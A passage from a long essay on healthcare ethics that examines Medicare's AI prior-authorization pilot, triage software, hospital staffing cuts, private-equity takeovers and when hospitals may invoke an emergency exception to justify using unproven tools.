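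CMS argues that much of this care does patients no good. Its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* cites risks such as bleeding and infection from needless procedures, and providers who abuse Medicare by selling expensive ones. The pilot leaves the coverage rules unchanged, excludes emergency care and requires a clinician to review every denial. If CMS is right, refusing these services isn't rationing, because they would not have helped.

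Critics object to how CMS pays the companies. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a company earns a share of the average cost of a service when it turns down a request that doesn't meet the rules. It earns nothing for an approval and bears the cost of every review. Suppose a review costs the company $30 and a denial that stands earns it $100. The company loses $30 if it approves a request and gains $70 if it denies the request and the denial stands. If the doctor resubmits and wins, the company has paid for two reviews and lost $60. With these invented figures, a wrongful denial pays better than an approval unless doctors resubmit and win more than about three quarters of the time. Audits can change this, because CMS cuts a company's pay for inaccurate decisions and can remove it from the pilot. CMS says the payment rules discourage wrongful denials, but whether they do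 depends on how strict the audits are.

Medicare's experiment with AI prior authorization started poorly. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes delays, denials and reports of patient harm in about 1,000 pages of records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained by suing the government. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026) covers later letters from CMS to four of the six companies. The New Jersey contractor, Genzeon, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter in February, some for 23 days, although its limit was three. CMS told the Washington contractor that its pattern of denials raised questions. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. The Arizona contractor, Zyter, blamed technical problems after a late start. The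 letters don't show whether any patient lost care they needed. In April, hospitals in Washington said that procedures they used to complete in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved.

Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports the best evidence so far. Hannah Neprash, Michael Barnett and colleagues compared health records from the six pilot states with those from the rest of the country. In the first half of 2026, patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer steroid injections for back pain than expected, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services. The gap was widest in the first three months, when the backlogs were worst, so some of the missing care may only have been delayed. The study measures the effect of the approval requirement as a whole, and an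 approval process run by fax, without AI, might have produced much the same drop. The dispute depends on whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, and Neprash says they can't yet tell.

WISeR was still running in early December 2026. In June, a House committee approved a spending bill that would have ended its funding, but the bill stalled, and in July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal. The temporary spending law that keeps the pilot going expires on 11 December, which gives opponents another chance to end it.

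### Where the savings go

In *Why Saying No to Patients in the United States Is So Hard* (1986), Daniels pointed out that a British doctor worked within a fixed national budget and could tell a patient who was refused care that the money would do more good for somebody else. An American doctor usually couldn't say this, because nothing guaranteed that the money saved would go to another patient.

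The two American cases fit this description differently. The government pays Medicare Advantage insurers a set amount per member, so an insurer that spends less on rehabilitation can offer better benefits elsewhere or keep more profit, though the law requires it to spend at least 85% of its revenue on care and related improvements. UnitedHealth admits to about $32 billion in operating earnings for 2023, but that figure covers the whole group and doesn't show how much, if any, came from shorter stays. In WISeR, Medicare keeps the savings apart from the companies' share. Those savings may help pay for other patients later, or may just reduce government spending.

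The same question applies to the sixth triage nurse, whose £300,000 a year gains 5 QALYs.

| Where the £300,000 goes | QALYs gained | QALYs lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stroke service at £20,000 per QALY | 15 | 5 | +10 |
| A scanner at £100,000 per QALY | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| Payments to the hospital's owners | 0 | 5 | −5 |

Keeping the money in health care isn't enough to justify the cut, as the scanner example shows. But a hospital that buys the scanner has made a choice that other patients could examine and argue about, because the money was meant for them. When the savings go to the owners, no patient gets better treatment that could be weighed against the death the nurse would have prevented, so a defence of the cut has to rest on something other than the finite budget.

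## The objection to worsening ordinary care to raise margins

A hospital that can't defend its staff cuts by pointing to a finite budget may point to its waiting room instead. Forty people are waiting, two nurses can't examine them all, and software that puts them in a rough order is better than no order. The same argument justifies the tool after an earthquake, and what it assumes about the patients is just as true on an ordinary Tuesday. Critics of cost-cutting answer that this hospital isn't entitled to the argument:

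1. The emergency exception excuses poor care only if nobody chose the baseline, which is what would happen to patients without the tool.
2. A hospital that sets its own staffing chooses the baseline.
3. Nobody may excuse poor care by pointing to a shortage they created.
4. So the exception doesn't cover a hospital that cut its own staff.

The four triage nurses the hospital cut from each shift would have prevented 12 deaths a year, according to the invented figures for the value of each extra nurse. Suppose the program catches half of those patients.

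| Triage desk | Extra deaths a year, compared with six nurses |
|---|---|
| Six nurses | 0 |
| Two nurses | 12 |
| Two nurses and the program | 6 |

The managers and a dead patient's family can agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about which row to compare the program with. They can both be right when the managers claim that the program saves six lives a year and the family replies that six more people die each year than before the cut.

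### What counts as choosing a shortage

Taken literally, the premise that nobody chose the baseline would rule out the earthquake hospital too, because its managers chose to have six triage nurses on a shift. Examining 400 casualties in three hours would have taken 12. Six more nurses on every shift would cost £1.8 million a year, at £300,000 each. If such an earthquake comes once in 50 years, the hospital would spend £90 million to be ready for one afternoon, and hardly anyone would blame it for spending that money on something else. The premise is more plausible if the exception covers shortages that a hospital could not reasonably have prevented. That clearly excludes the cost-cutting hospital, which was preventing its shortage until last year.

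The premise about staffing treats the hospital as a single person. The two nurses on duty didn't set the rota, so if they miss a patient they had no time to examine, they have the same excuse as nurses after an earthquake, but the managers who set the rota don't have that excuse. A manager who cut the posts in good faith, expecting the program to catch everyone the nurses would have caught, has a partial excuse for the first few months. But managers write new rotas all the time, so once they have reason to doubt the program, keeping two nurses is a new decision. One hospital's records may not give them that reason for a long time.

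The premise about excuses doesn't forbid using the program. Suppose a ferry company sells half its lifeboats and buys cheap rafts. If the ferry sinks, the captain should put people in the rafts, and everyone who survives in one is better off for it. But the company can't answer the families of the drowned by saying that a raft is better than the sea. Similarly, being better than nothing can be a good reason to switch the program on, but it doesn't answer a complaint about the missing nurses.

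### A higher margin without fewer nurses

A margin can also rise without any cut. Levin and colleagues estimated the finances of the three American emergency departments where nurses rated critically ill patients correctly somewhat more often after the departments introduced a triage tool. The departments added no staff or space. The estimates cover the 180 days before and the 180 days after the change, and exclude patients who left early.

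| | Before | After | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 81,464 | 89,259 | Measured |
| Median stay | 311 min | 292 min | Measured |
| Revenue | $138.3m | $153.7m | Measured, with adjustments |
| Cost, hospital accounting | $130.3m | $133.2m | Modelled |
| Cost, policy accounting | $130.3m | $144.8m | Modelled |
| Operating margin, hospital accounting | 5.8% | 13.4% | Modelled |
| Operating margin, policy accounting | 5.8% | 5.8% | Modelled |

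Levin and colleagues took revenue from billing records, but they capped it at $7,241 per visit, estimated it for the 3% of visits with no figure, and counted only part of the payment for patients admitted to a ward. They estimated costs rather than measuring them. The starting margin of 5.8% comes from a national report on emergency department profits, adjusted for these departments' mix of insurers and admissions. They worked backwards from that margin to the cost before the tool was introduced, then used two accounting methods to estimate the cost afterwards.

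Hospital accounting treats 70% of the cost as fixed, because a department has to pay for its standing staff, rooms and equipment however many patients come. Another 20% is supplies and medicines, which rise with the number of visits. The last 10% is overtime and contract staff, which the model left unchanged. With 9.6% more visits, only the supplies and medicines cost more, so most of the extra revenue becomes margin. (A fifth of the cost growing by 9.6% would come to $2.5 million, slightly less than the $2.9 million that Levin and colleagues give.)

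Policy accounting assigns every visit the same average cost, about $1,600, so total costs should rise in proportion to visits. In the published results, however, costs rise in proportion to revenue, which fixes the margin at 5.8%. At a constant $1,600 a visit, the margin would be about 7.2%, because revenue per visit also rose slightly.

The better accounting method depends on the period. Over six months with the same rota and the same rooms, hospital accounting is closer to what a finance director would see. Over several years, a department with 10% more patients will probably need more nurses, in which case nursing pay is no longer a fixed cost. Standing labour is also fixed only as long as managers don't cut it. Managers find such cuts tempting because standing labour makes up 60% of the cost in the model, and cutting it by a tenth would save about $7.8 million in 180 days and raise the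 margin to roughly 11.5% without the tool.

The tool probably caused only part of the gain. By Levin and colleagues' adjusted estimate, it shortened the typical stay by 15.6 minutes, or 5%. In their model of a full department, that makes room for about 5% more visits, roughly half of the observed rise. On that basis, the tool would account for about $5.6 million of the extra $12.6 million in margin, and the new margin would be a little above 9% under hospital accounting. Some of the other additional patients may have been returning after the pandemic, because the "before" period at the earliest site covers the winter of 2020–21.

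Levin and colleagues also have a stake in the result. Danaher funded the study, and its subsidiary Radiometer sells the tool. Levin and a co-author are entitled to royalties, as is Johns Hopkins University, where researchers developed the tool. Six of the eight authors have worked for Danaher companies or received research money from one. The choice of accounting method matters a great deal to a seller. For a 5% gain in efficiency, a hospital could pay up to $66.02 a visit for the tool without losing money under hospital accounting, but only $4.69 under policy accounting. Levin and colleagues conclude that hospitals should use hospital accounting. Their reasons are respectable, and they have published the model so that others can enter their own figures.

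Even with these doubts, the objection does not fit the three departments well. Their revenue rose because they treated more people, and patients' stays became shorter. But the same staff handled 9.6% more visits, so each visit got about 9% less staff time. Whether patients lost anything depends on how the tool changed the nurses' workload.

### More care, more patients or fewer staff

Suppose a department has 300 hours of nursing a day for 200 patients, or 90 minutes each. A tool then does five minutes of that work for each patient, leaving 85 minutes of work for the nurses.

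| What the hospital does | Patients | Nursing hours | Minutes per patient | Compared with the 85 needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives each patient more care | 200 | 300 | 90 | 5 extra |
| Treats more patients | 211 | 300 | 85 | Enough |
| Cuts staff by the time saved | 200 | 283 | 85 | Enough |
| Cuts staff by a fifth | 200 | 240 | 72 | 13 missing |

Only the deep cut makes care worse than it was before the tool. Treating more patients gives 11 more people the same care. The small cut leaves patients as they were and lets the hospital keep the whole gain, so critics can object that patients don't benefit from the tool, but not that it harms them.

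This depends on the tool saving five minutes per patient. If it saves only one, each patient still needs 89 minutes of nursing work, and both adding patients and making the small staff cut leave everyone four minutes short. Adding patients is then easier to defend, because 11 more people get care in exchange for what the other 200 lose, a kind of trade that fair limits on spending can allow. Cutting staff takes the same four minutes from patients to increase the hospital's margin.

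Levin and colleagues measured how long patients stayed, which is a weak guide to how much nursing time the tool saved. Much of an emergency visit is waiting, so cutting a patient's wait by 16 minutes doesn't save 16 minutes of nursing time. A hospital that assumes 5% shorter stays mean it needs 5% fewer nurses will probably cut too many. Levin and colleagues do model a similar cut for departments with stable patient numbers, where the hospital trims overtime and contract staff by 5%. The tool then pays for itself only if it costs less than $8.00 a visit, compared with $66.02 in a full department. By their accounting, a hospital with a queue gains far more from treating extra patients than from cutting overtime, so the financial pressure to cut staff is strongest in departments without a queue.

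There is less evidence on giving each patient more care. *The Impact of a Planned Change to Nurse Staffing Levels* describes three emergency departments that began setting nurse numbers by how many patients arrived. Afterwards nurses were less exhausted and more satisfied with their jobs, and more of them thought care had improved. This is encouraging, but the nurses had probably wanted the change, and there was no comparison group. *Nurse Staffing and Emergency Department Crowding* covers hospitals in ten American states. Where the share of emergency nurses who reported too few staff was one standard deviation higher, patients stayed 8.5 minutes longer, and another 0.4% of them left without being seen. By that estimate, if staffing worsened by a little under two standard deviations on this measure, the longer stays could cancel the tool's 15.6-minute saving.

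### What followed when private-equity firms bought hospitals

Private-equity firms are a useful test case because they buy hospitals to make a return, and cutting staff is a common way to get one. They buy with money from investors and lenders, and the hospital usually has to repay the loans. About 11% of discharges from non-government American hospitals in 2017 came from a hospital that such a firm owned or had owned, according to *Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions*.

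The most relevant study, by Sneha Kannan, Zirui Song and colleagues, appeared in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in September 2025. As Miller describes in *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity*, the researchers used Medicare records from 2009 to 2019 to compare 49 hospitals, before and after a private-equity firm bought them, with 293 similar hospitals that no such firm had bought. Relative to the comparison group, the 49 hospitals cut salary spending by 18% in their emergency departments and 16% in intensive care, and employed 11.6% fewer full-time staff overall. Deaths in the emergency department rose by seven per 10,000 visits, a 13% increase from 52.

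Seven deaths per 10,000 is well above the four or so that a triage tool might prevent on the most favourable modelled figures. The comparison is rough because Medicare patients are mostly over 65 and die more often than other emergency patients. Still, if a hospital made cuts like these and bought an excellent tool, the cuts could easily cause more deaths than the tool prevented.

The staffing cuts are the most likely cause of the extra deaths, though the study can't prove it because new owners change many things at once. Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds* notes that the researchers didn't compare private-equity purchases with other kinds of takeover, and that the patients' recorded characteristics showed no clear change. Deaths in intensive care did not rise significantly, although spending there fell by nearly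 as much as in emergency departments, possibly because the hospitals transferred more of their sicker patients, some of whom may have died elsewhere. Kannan and colleagues conclude that such cuts may "compromise the ability of a hospital to provide care".

An earlier study by several of the same researchers also found 25% more preventable harm to inpatients, such as infections, after private-equity purchases. BIDMC's *Study Shows Patient Care Experience Worsened After Private Equity Acquisition of Hospitals* (2025) reports that patients' ratings kept falling each year after the purchase, compared with ratings at other hospitals.

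However, Gao, Kim and Sevilir, in *Private Equity in the Hospital Industry*, found "no clear evidence of worsening patient outcomes". The number of core medical workers fell after a purchase but soon recovered, while the cuts in administrative staff were permanent, and the hospitals became more profitable. If a hospital can do the same medical work with fewer administrators, patients lose nothing. This result and that of Kannan and colleagues could both be true, because an average across a whole hospital can hide worse care in the emergency department. Still, Gao, Kim and Sevilir's result is a reason not to assume that every purchase harms patients.

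German hospitals provide a more striking exception. According to *Hospital acquisitions and 30-day mortality after acute myocardial infarction and stroke*, the share of heart attack patients who died within 30 days fell by 1.24 percentage points over the three years after a takeover, from a starting rate of 12.8%. The hospitals became more likely to run a laboratory for opening blocked heart arteries, and they had more nurses per patient for about two years. The lower death rate after such extensive changes supports the reply that greater efficiency need not worsen care. The objection should therefore apply to cuts that remove care faster than better methods replace it, not to reorganisation itself.

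An owner that chooses to understaff a hospital can also pass the shortage on to the next owner. *Financial Health After Private Equity Hospitals Are Sold* follows 36 hospitals sold by their first private-equity owners. Compared with other buyers, second private-equity owners raised spending, which lowered operating margins. The extra money may have gone to nurses, or to rent or administration. A new owner isn't to blame for the staffing it inherits, but if it keeps that staffing for years when it could afford more nurses, it is also choosing the shortage.

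### Nurse numbers and deaths on ordinary wards

Most research on staffing and deaths concerns wards, where patients stay for days. In *Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff*, Saville, Jones and colleagues (2025) linked rotas to the records of 626,313 patients in four English hospital groups. They counted a day as understaffed if the ward had fewer nursing hours per patient than its own average. Each such day during the first five days of a stay raised a patient's risk of death by about 8%, and five in a row would raise it by around 46%.

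They also estimated that ending shortages of registered nurses and support workers would cost £2,778 per QALY, counting only staff pay. This is far below both NICE's range and the York estimate. If shorter hospital stays are also counted, the extra staff would save money. Agency nurses prevent 62% fewer deaths than permanent staff when they fill the same gaps, so a hospital that uses the time a tool saves to cut agency shifts takes a smaller risk than one that cuts permanent posts.

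In Japan, Morioka, Moriwaki and colleagues (2026), in *Hospital Nurse Understaffing and Patient Mortality, Readmission, and Length of Stay*, matched 28,846 patients on understaffed wards with similar patients on adequately staffed ones. Patients on the understaffed wards got about 28 minutes less nursing a day, and 3.1% of them died in hospital, against 2.8% of the other group, a difference of 98 deaths. Low staffing on the day shift was associated with more deaths, but low staffing in the evening and at night was not. All nine hospitals met the country's highest staffing standard for general wards, so the study provides little evidence about nights when staffing is dangerously low.

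Research that measures understaffing against a ward's own average can show that an understaffed day is more dangerous than a normal one, but not whether normal staffing is good enough. This matters when the hospital has chosen the baseline. If it permanently cuts a ward from 5.3 hours of nursing per patient a day to 4, within a year or so the ward's average is 4, and about half its days count as adequately staffed.

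*Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes* avoids the problem by comparing nursing hours with what patients needed. In eight public hospitals in Catalonia, patients needed an average of 4.5 hours of nursing a day and the wards had 2.6. Patients whose wards covered more than 90% of their needs were 59% less likely to die in hospital. That difference is too large to be due entirely to nursing. Sicker patients are more likely to die, and they also need more hours, so the same number of nurses covers less of their needs. Better coverage probably does reduce deaths, but the study isn't a reliable guide to how many deaths hiring more nurses would prevent.

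### Unions and hospitals

Nurses' unions make the chosen-baseline argument in their own terms. In spring 2024, hundreds of nurses protested in San Francisco outside Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system. 404 Media's *Nurses Protest 'Deeply Troubling' Use of AI in Hospitals* quotes Michelle Gutierrez Vo, a co-president of the California Nurses Association, as saying that Kaiser's use of AI tools harmed patients, "all in service of boosting profits". Nurses at the protest expected hospitals to automate part of their work and then give each of them more patients. They also wanted a say in which tools hospitals adopt. The association's parent union argued that a nurse notices the smell of a patient's breath or a change in skin tone, which software often misses.

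Kaiser answered that its AI tools don't make medical decisions and that care teams remain in charge. It estimated that its Advance Alert system, which checks patients' data every hour, saves 500 lives a year. If so, that is a strong reason to keep the system, but it doesn't address the worry about patients per nurse, because the system can save some patients while others die from having fewer nurses.

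The dispute has since moved to New York. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that members of the New York State Nurses Association told the city council in November 2025 that big private hospitals were spending on AI and executives while their units stayed short of staff. In January 2026, 15,000 nurses in the city went on strike for safer staffing. Mount Sinai, one of the hospital systems where they work, has an AI agent called Sofiya that phones patients before a heart procedure. The department's director credits it with saving more than 200 nursing hours in five months, although a nurse testified that colleagues still have to check its work. Even ignoring the time spent checking, 200 hours in five months is about nine hours a week, roughly a quarter of one nurse's job. That is useful, but cutting a whole post because of it would remove about four times as many nursing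 hours as it saves.

Some tools add work for staff. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser hospital, estimates that about half the alerts from its central monitoring team are false, and staff have to check each one. Kaiser says it tests its systems rigorously. UC Davis Health in California dropped a chest sensor called BioButton after about a year. Nurses had found its alerts vague, and the hospital, which ran the sensor alongside its existing monitoring, saw no clear advantage over full care. If the hospital had cut nursing staff first, it would have been comparing the sensor with worse care, and the sensor might have looked much better.

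It is not yet clear how Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina will use the staff time it saves with AI. In December 2026 it announced that an AI voice agent called Sage would answer its nurse triage line at all eight of its locations (Hughes, 2026, *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*). Sage collects details from callers and diverts those who don't need clinical advice. *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the share of calls going straight to a triage nurse fell from 75% to 26% in the pilot, and that the institute expects to save 7,200 hours of staff time a year.

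At 1,800 hours a year for a full-time nurse, 7,200 hours is the work of four nurses, or half a nurse per location. If those nurses spend the time on patients with severe side effects from chemotherapy, the institute gives more care per patient. If it doesn't replace the next four nurses who leave, it cuts staff by the time saved, which would be harmless only if the agent recognises urgent calls. Yesil's example is a slight fever, which can be the first sign of a deadly infection in someone on chemotherapy. A caller may mention it in passing while trying to move an appointment. Yesil rightly wants hospitals to track how many urgent calls the agent passes on correctly, because nurses would also get fewer calls if it missed some.

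### Patients already in the waiting room

The best reply to the objection is that it doesn't help the patient waiting now. A woman with chest pain at the cost-cutting hospital is safer with the program than without it, regardless of who cut the nursing staff. Refusing to use it would punish her for the managers' decision. This is a decisive reason for the two nurses to use the program today, and the objection, properly understood, is compatible with that.

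It is less decisive for a regulator, whose rules affect what hospitals do next. Suppose a regulator forbids hospitals to use triage software until they restore the nurses they cut. By the figures in the table above, a hospital that restores them goes from six extra deaths a year to none, and one that refuses goes from six to 12. The ban saves lives overall only if more than half of the hospitals restore their nurses. Requiring hospitals to restore the nurses, while letting them keep the software in the meantime, would do better than the ban in either case.

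The reply also assumes that the managers would have cut the nursing posts without the program. If they cut the posts only because the program made the cut look safe, the six extra deaths are partly the result of buying the program.

### Hospitals that would otherwise close

A hospital that loses money for long enough closes, and its patients then travel further for all their care. Suppose a hospital with £100 million in revenue loses £1 million a year. Cutting four triage nurses per shift saves £1.2 million and raises its margin from −1% to +0.2%. If the alternative is closure, and closure would kill more than six people a year, the cut is the better choice. The managers could also fairly claim that they didn't choose the baseline, if they had first looked for less harmful savings. At a hospital that already has a 5.8% margin, the same cut raises the margin to 7% but isn't needed to prevent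 closure.

Private-equity firms often describe their purchases as rescues. Miller, Song and colleagues found in 2024 that the firms tend to buy hospitals in better financial health, because those can carry more debt. Gao and colleagues found that the hospitals they studied were no more likely to close after the purchase, which is some defence of the firms but not evidence of a rescue. Two hospital groups with private-equity backing, Steward and Prospect, have since gone bankrupt. A hospital can test the rescue argument by opening its accounts to scrutiny, since they show whether the margin was negative before the cut and where the money went afterwards.

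The three departments with the triage tool suggest a less harmful way to earn a margin, which is to treat more people with the same staff. If a full hospital can raise its revenue this way, the need for money is a weak reason to cut nurses first. A small rural hospital with few patients doesn't have this option, and the closure argument is probably strongest there.

### Shortages that nobody chose

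Saville and colleagues say that understaffing sometimes comes from unfilled vacancies and sometimes from hospitals' decisions to limit the number of nurses. In England 10.6% of registered nursing posts, about 43,000, were vacant. A hospital that has money for six nurses but only two applicants hasn't chosen its baseline in the way that a hospital with money for only two has, so the emergency exception fits it better. The Catalan hospitals are public and still had far fewer nursing hours than their patients needed, so a shortage doesn't prove that anybody was seeking a profit. It may only reflect the choices of whoever set the hospitals' budgets.

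In The Nation's *There Is No ‘Nursing Shortage.’ There’s Just a Good Nursing Job Shortage*, from about 2019, union officials argue that the United States has plenty of nurses, but employers won't pay for enough posts or make the work bearable. Linda Aiken, who studies nursing at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks it is tempting for a large hospital to look at its wage bill and wonder what difference 100 nurses make. Her research found lower patient mortality in California, which limits the number of patients per nurse by law, than in states where nurses had more patients. Saville and colleagues describe how having too few nurses on a ward can cause burnout, which leads more nurses to resign. Today's vacancies may therefore result from staffing cuts made years ago.

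Most real shortages are partly chosen and partly unavoidable, so it makes more sense to ask how much of a shortage the hospital chose. Suppose a hospital needs six triage nurses on a shift, could recruit four at the going wage, and employs two. It could not have hired the fifth and sixth nurses at that wage, but it chose to do without the third and fourth. Because the first nurses added save the most patients, those two would have prevented nine of the 12 deaths caused by the shortage. The hospital is responsible for all nine, although it chose only half of the shortage. It could object that the going wage limits how many nurses it can hire, and that paying more would mostly take nurses from nearby hospitals. That is a good defence only if it already pays at least what those hospitals pay.

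## Deciding when an emergency begins and ends, and who checks the tool

A hospital may call a shortage an emergency to excuse poor care, or avoid doing so to look in control. In the United States, states formally decide whether to use crisis standards of care, as Quan explains in *Addressing Shortcomings in Contingency Standards of Care*. States have prepared unevenly. Quan cites a 2020 review of 31 American crisis plans, only 16 of which had clear triggers and lines of responsibility.

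Different officials may act in an emergency. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Evolving Crisis Standards of Care and Ongoing Lessons from COVID-19* (2022), Howard Backer, who works on disaster medicine for California, named governors, health officers and directors of emergency medical services. Their orders can let hospitals give each nurse more patients, or let retired and out-of-state staff work. Idaho's health department, advised by a committee, activated crisis standards of care in the north of the state in early September 2021 and statewide later that month, then lifted them for most of the state in November.

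Some of the hardest-hit states never made a declaration. New York didn't in the first wave, and neither did California, Texas or Florida. Backer credits California's extra staff, relaxed rules and transfers between hospitals with keeping the state out of crisis standards, though he concedes that the state came right up to the threshold. Quan thinks hospitals in such states often rationed care much as they would have under a crisis plan, but without one. Both could be right, since some hospitals can be overwhelmed while the state average looks tolerable.

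### In crisis without a declaration

For *Experiences of US Clinicians Contending With Health Care Resource Scarcity* (2023), Butler, Wightman and colleagues interviewed 23 clinicians by phone or video between December 2020 and December 2021. Eleven worked in California, five in Minnesota, four in Idaho and three in Texas. All but two were physicians, and 14 worked in intensive care. Two researchers separately labelled the ideas in the transcripts, then grouped the labels into themes.

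Several of the clinicians believed they had been working in a crisis long before any declaration, or without one. One in Minnesota said, "Almost nobody has been in [an official] crisis, but we've been in crisis." An intensive care doctor in Idaho said that all the intensive care specialists wanted a statewide declaration, but their hospitals' administrators denied that crisis standards applied.

Where a declaration was made, it changed little at the bedside. One Idaho hospital never activated the triage committee in its plan, so beds went to whoever came first or happened to phone when one was free. Clinicians made the other choices alone. A clinician in Minnesota, with one place in a long-term unit and two patients who needed it, gave it without much thought to the patient aged about 50 rather than the one aged 80.

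Some clinicians may not have known whether their state had activated crisis standards. Of the 21 who filled in a background survey, 15 said their state had declared crisis capacity and two didn't know. Only nine of the 23 clinicians worked in Idaho or Minnesota, so at least six of those 15 worked in California or Texas, which by Quan's account never activated crisis standards. They may have been thinking of another emergency order, but a declaration is unlikely to guide clinicians who can't identify it.

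The study can't show whether the clinicians or the administrators were right. The researchers interviewed no administrators, and they recruited many participants through other participants, who may have shared their views. Clinicians admitted that they saw only part of the hospital. One received messages that nine patients were waiting for an intensive care bed, but knew only the patients already in the unit. A doctor on a full ward can believe that the hospital is in crisis when other wards have room. Butler and colleagues recommend including frontline clinicians in the planning, which would give each side some of the information it lacks.

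### The stage with few rules

Quan's main criticism concerns contingency care, in which hospitals change their methods but should get about the same results. Far more hospitals used it during the pandemic than entered crisis care. Yet it usually lacks the triage teams and written priorities that crisis plans often provide, and the doctor at the bedside decides. For example, a patient who no longer benefits from intensive care may keep the bed because there is no rule for moving them, while the next patient, perhaps from a poorer hospital, waits.

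Quan also doubts that the results stay the same. During a staff shortage, Massachusetts told hospitals to postpone half of their non-urgent operations. A patient who waits many months for a new hip may need stronger painkillers and a harder operation later, but that harm won't appear in the hospital's figures for the month. Giving each nurse more patients may also cause harm that is easy to miss, since Saville and colleagues linked understaffed days to more deaths. A hospital that stretches its nurses that far is no longer providing contingency care, even if it says it is.

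Quan proposes written ethical guidance in each hospital, state centres that arrange transfers, and automatic triggers. A trigger would use a tested measure, such as the resources a hospital has left, to determine when officials must activate crisis standards. Triggers are a good remedy when administrators put off a declaration, but officials can't tell from a count of the remaining staff why the others are missing.

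Suppose an emergency begins when more than 12 patients are waiting per triage nurse. A hospital that has cut four of its six triage nurses to save money, and has 40 patients waiting, has 20 per nurse, so it would be in an emergency on an ordinary day. The trigger works better if it also counts the nurses the hospital chose not to employ. With all six counted, there are about seven patients per nurse, which is below the threshold. Somebody outside the hospital has to decide which vacancies were chosen, since managers would otherwise describe every vacancy as unavoidable.

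### Nurses and ventilators

Most crisis plans are about ventilators, but in the pandemic hospitals were often short of staff instead. Butler, Webster and Diekema, in *Staffing crisis capacity*, argue that the usual rule of choosing the patients most likely to survive doesn't fit a staff shortage. A ventilator can't usually be shared, and everyone who needs one will probably die without it. Nurses can divide their time among many patients, who need it in different amounts and for different reasons, so it isn't clear which patients the rule would rank or what those ranked lowest would go without.

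Butler and colleagues propose two other rules for a staffing crisis. The first is to stop admitting low-risk patients, such as stable people who need a little oxygen, and instead send them home with an oxygen supply, a fingertip sensor and regular calls from a nurse. The second is to stop giving treatments that take a lot of staff time and rarely help. Extracorporeal life support, in which a machine does the work of the heart or lungs, can occupy two nurses for weeks. If those nurses could instead look after four other intensive care patients and raise each one's chance of survival by five percentage points, the machine would have to raise its own patient's chance by more than 20 points to be the better use of their time.

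Together, the two rules come close to favouring the patients who would gain most from treatment. The first leaves out people who would probably recover anyway, and the second withholds treatment from people it probably would not save. Butler and colleagues accept that nobody can rank everything a nurse does, so they would restrict care only in extreme cases, such as resuscitation for patients with several failing organs. Disability advocates have objected to rules that exclude a whole category of people without assessing each person. This objection applies here too, although multiple organ failure predicts death far better than an intellectual disability does.

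A rule that sends low-risk patients home makes the accuracy of a triage tool more important. If a program gives a low rating to a man with a slow internal bleed, he normally waits at the hospital, where somebody may notice that he has turned grey. Under this rule, the same mistake sends him home, miles from a surgeon. A hospital that changes what a level 4 rating means should therefore recheck whether the tool is good enough to assign it.

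### Five conditions for the exception

A hospital could reasonably claim the emergency exception for a triage tool if it met five conditions:

1. The shortage has an outside cause.
2. A trigger that the hospital stated beforehand has been reached.
3. The exception has an end date.
4. No less harmful option is available.
5. The hospital is working to restore normal care.

Requiring an outside cause keeps a hospital from excusing poor care by pointing to a shortage it could reasonably have prevented. If the hospital could have prevented part of the shortage, the exception covers only the rest.

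The trigger for declaring an emergency has to exist beforehand, because people under pressure can always find a reason to act or to wait. If the trigger is a number that both nurses and managers can look up, they can't argue for months about whether they are in a crisis. A fixed number will sometimes be wrong, for example when a coach crash brings in 30 badly injured people but the hospital still doesn't meet the trigger. The hospital could let a senior doctor override the trigger for 24 hours and explain the decision afterwards.

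If an emergency exception allowing the use of a triage tool has an end date, managers who want to keep using the tool have to give reasons for renewing the exception. Otherwise, the tool stays in use until somebody objects, and the people it harms seldom know that it harmed them. In many American states, a governor's emergency declaration similarly lapses after 30 or 60 days unless the governor or the legislature renews it.

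The fourth condition is needed because the case for the tool compares using it with not using it, but a hospital usually has other options. It might call in nurses from other wards, send stable patients to a hospital with room, or use the tool only for people no nurse can reach. It could also use the tool more safely, for instance by having nurses examine the patients it would keep waiting. If one of these options would do less harm, the emergency doesn't justify the more harmful one.

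The last condition is that the hospital must work to restore normal care while the exception is in force. An end date limits how long the exception can last, but it doesn't require the hospital to recruit nurses. Without a duty to restore normal care, a tool that works fairly well removes the pressure to do so. The duty should include the care that the hospital put off, such as the postponed hip operations, since those patients bore part of the burden of the emergency.

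#### When the shortage doesn't end

End dates suit short emergencies such as earthquakes. At the National Academies workshop, Andrew Garrett, an adviser to the US health department, said hospitals usually plan to handle a surge in patients by having staff work harder for some days or weeks and, if that isn't enough, borrowing people from elsewhere. In the pandemic, staff couldn't keep up the pace, and other hospitals had nobody to lend. Ryan Maves, an intensive care doctor, asked when such a situation stops being a disaster and becomes normal.

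A health system that has been short of nurses for 20 years may never return to normal care. Renewing the emergency exception every month would make its end date meaningless, but letting it lapse and switching off a useful tool would give patients worse care just to follow a rule.

The emergency exception that lets a hospital use an unproven tool should expire after a fixed period, perhaps six months. The hospital may then keep the tool only if it passes the tests that would apply in ordinary times. If the shortage continues, it counts as a limit on care that somebody has to defend openly. A poor country may well be able to defend it, because it has too few nurses and is training more.

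This solution has a drawback, since a useful tool may fail the tests because there aren't enough records or money to study it. A regulator could grant one extension to finish the study. If there are still no results after that, it is hard to see any basis for claiming that the tool helps.

### Testing in stages

Ordinary tests need not mean one huge trial. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues describe a framework by McCradden and colleagues that moves from old data to a silent period and then to evaluation in use. Their plan for SERP, the Singapore risk score, follows the same order. Adding an audit that never stops gives four stages:

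| Stage | What happens | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Past data | Researchers run the tool on old records | Whether it suits today's patients |
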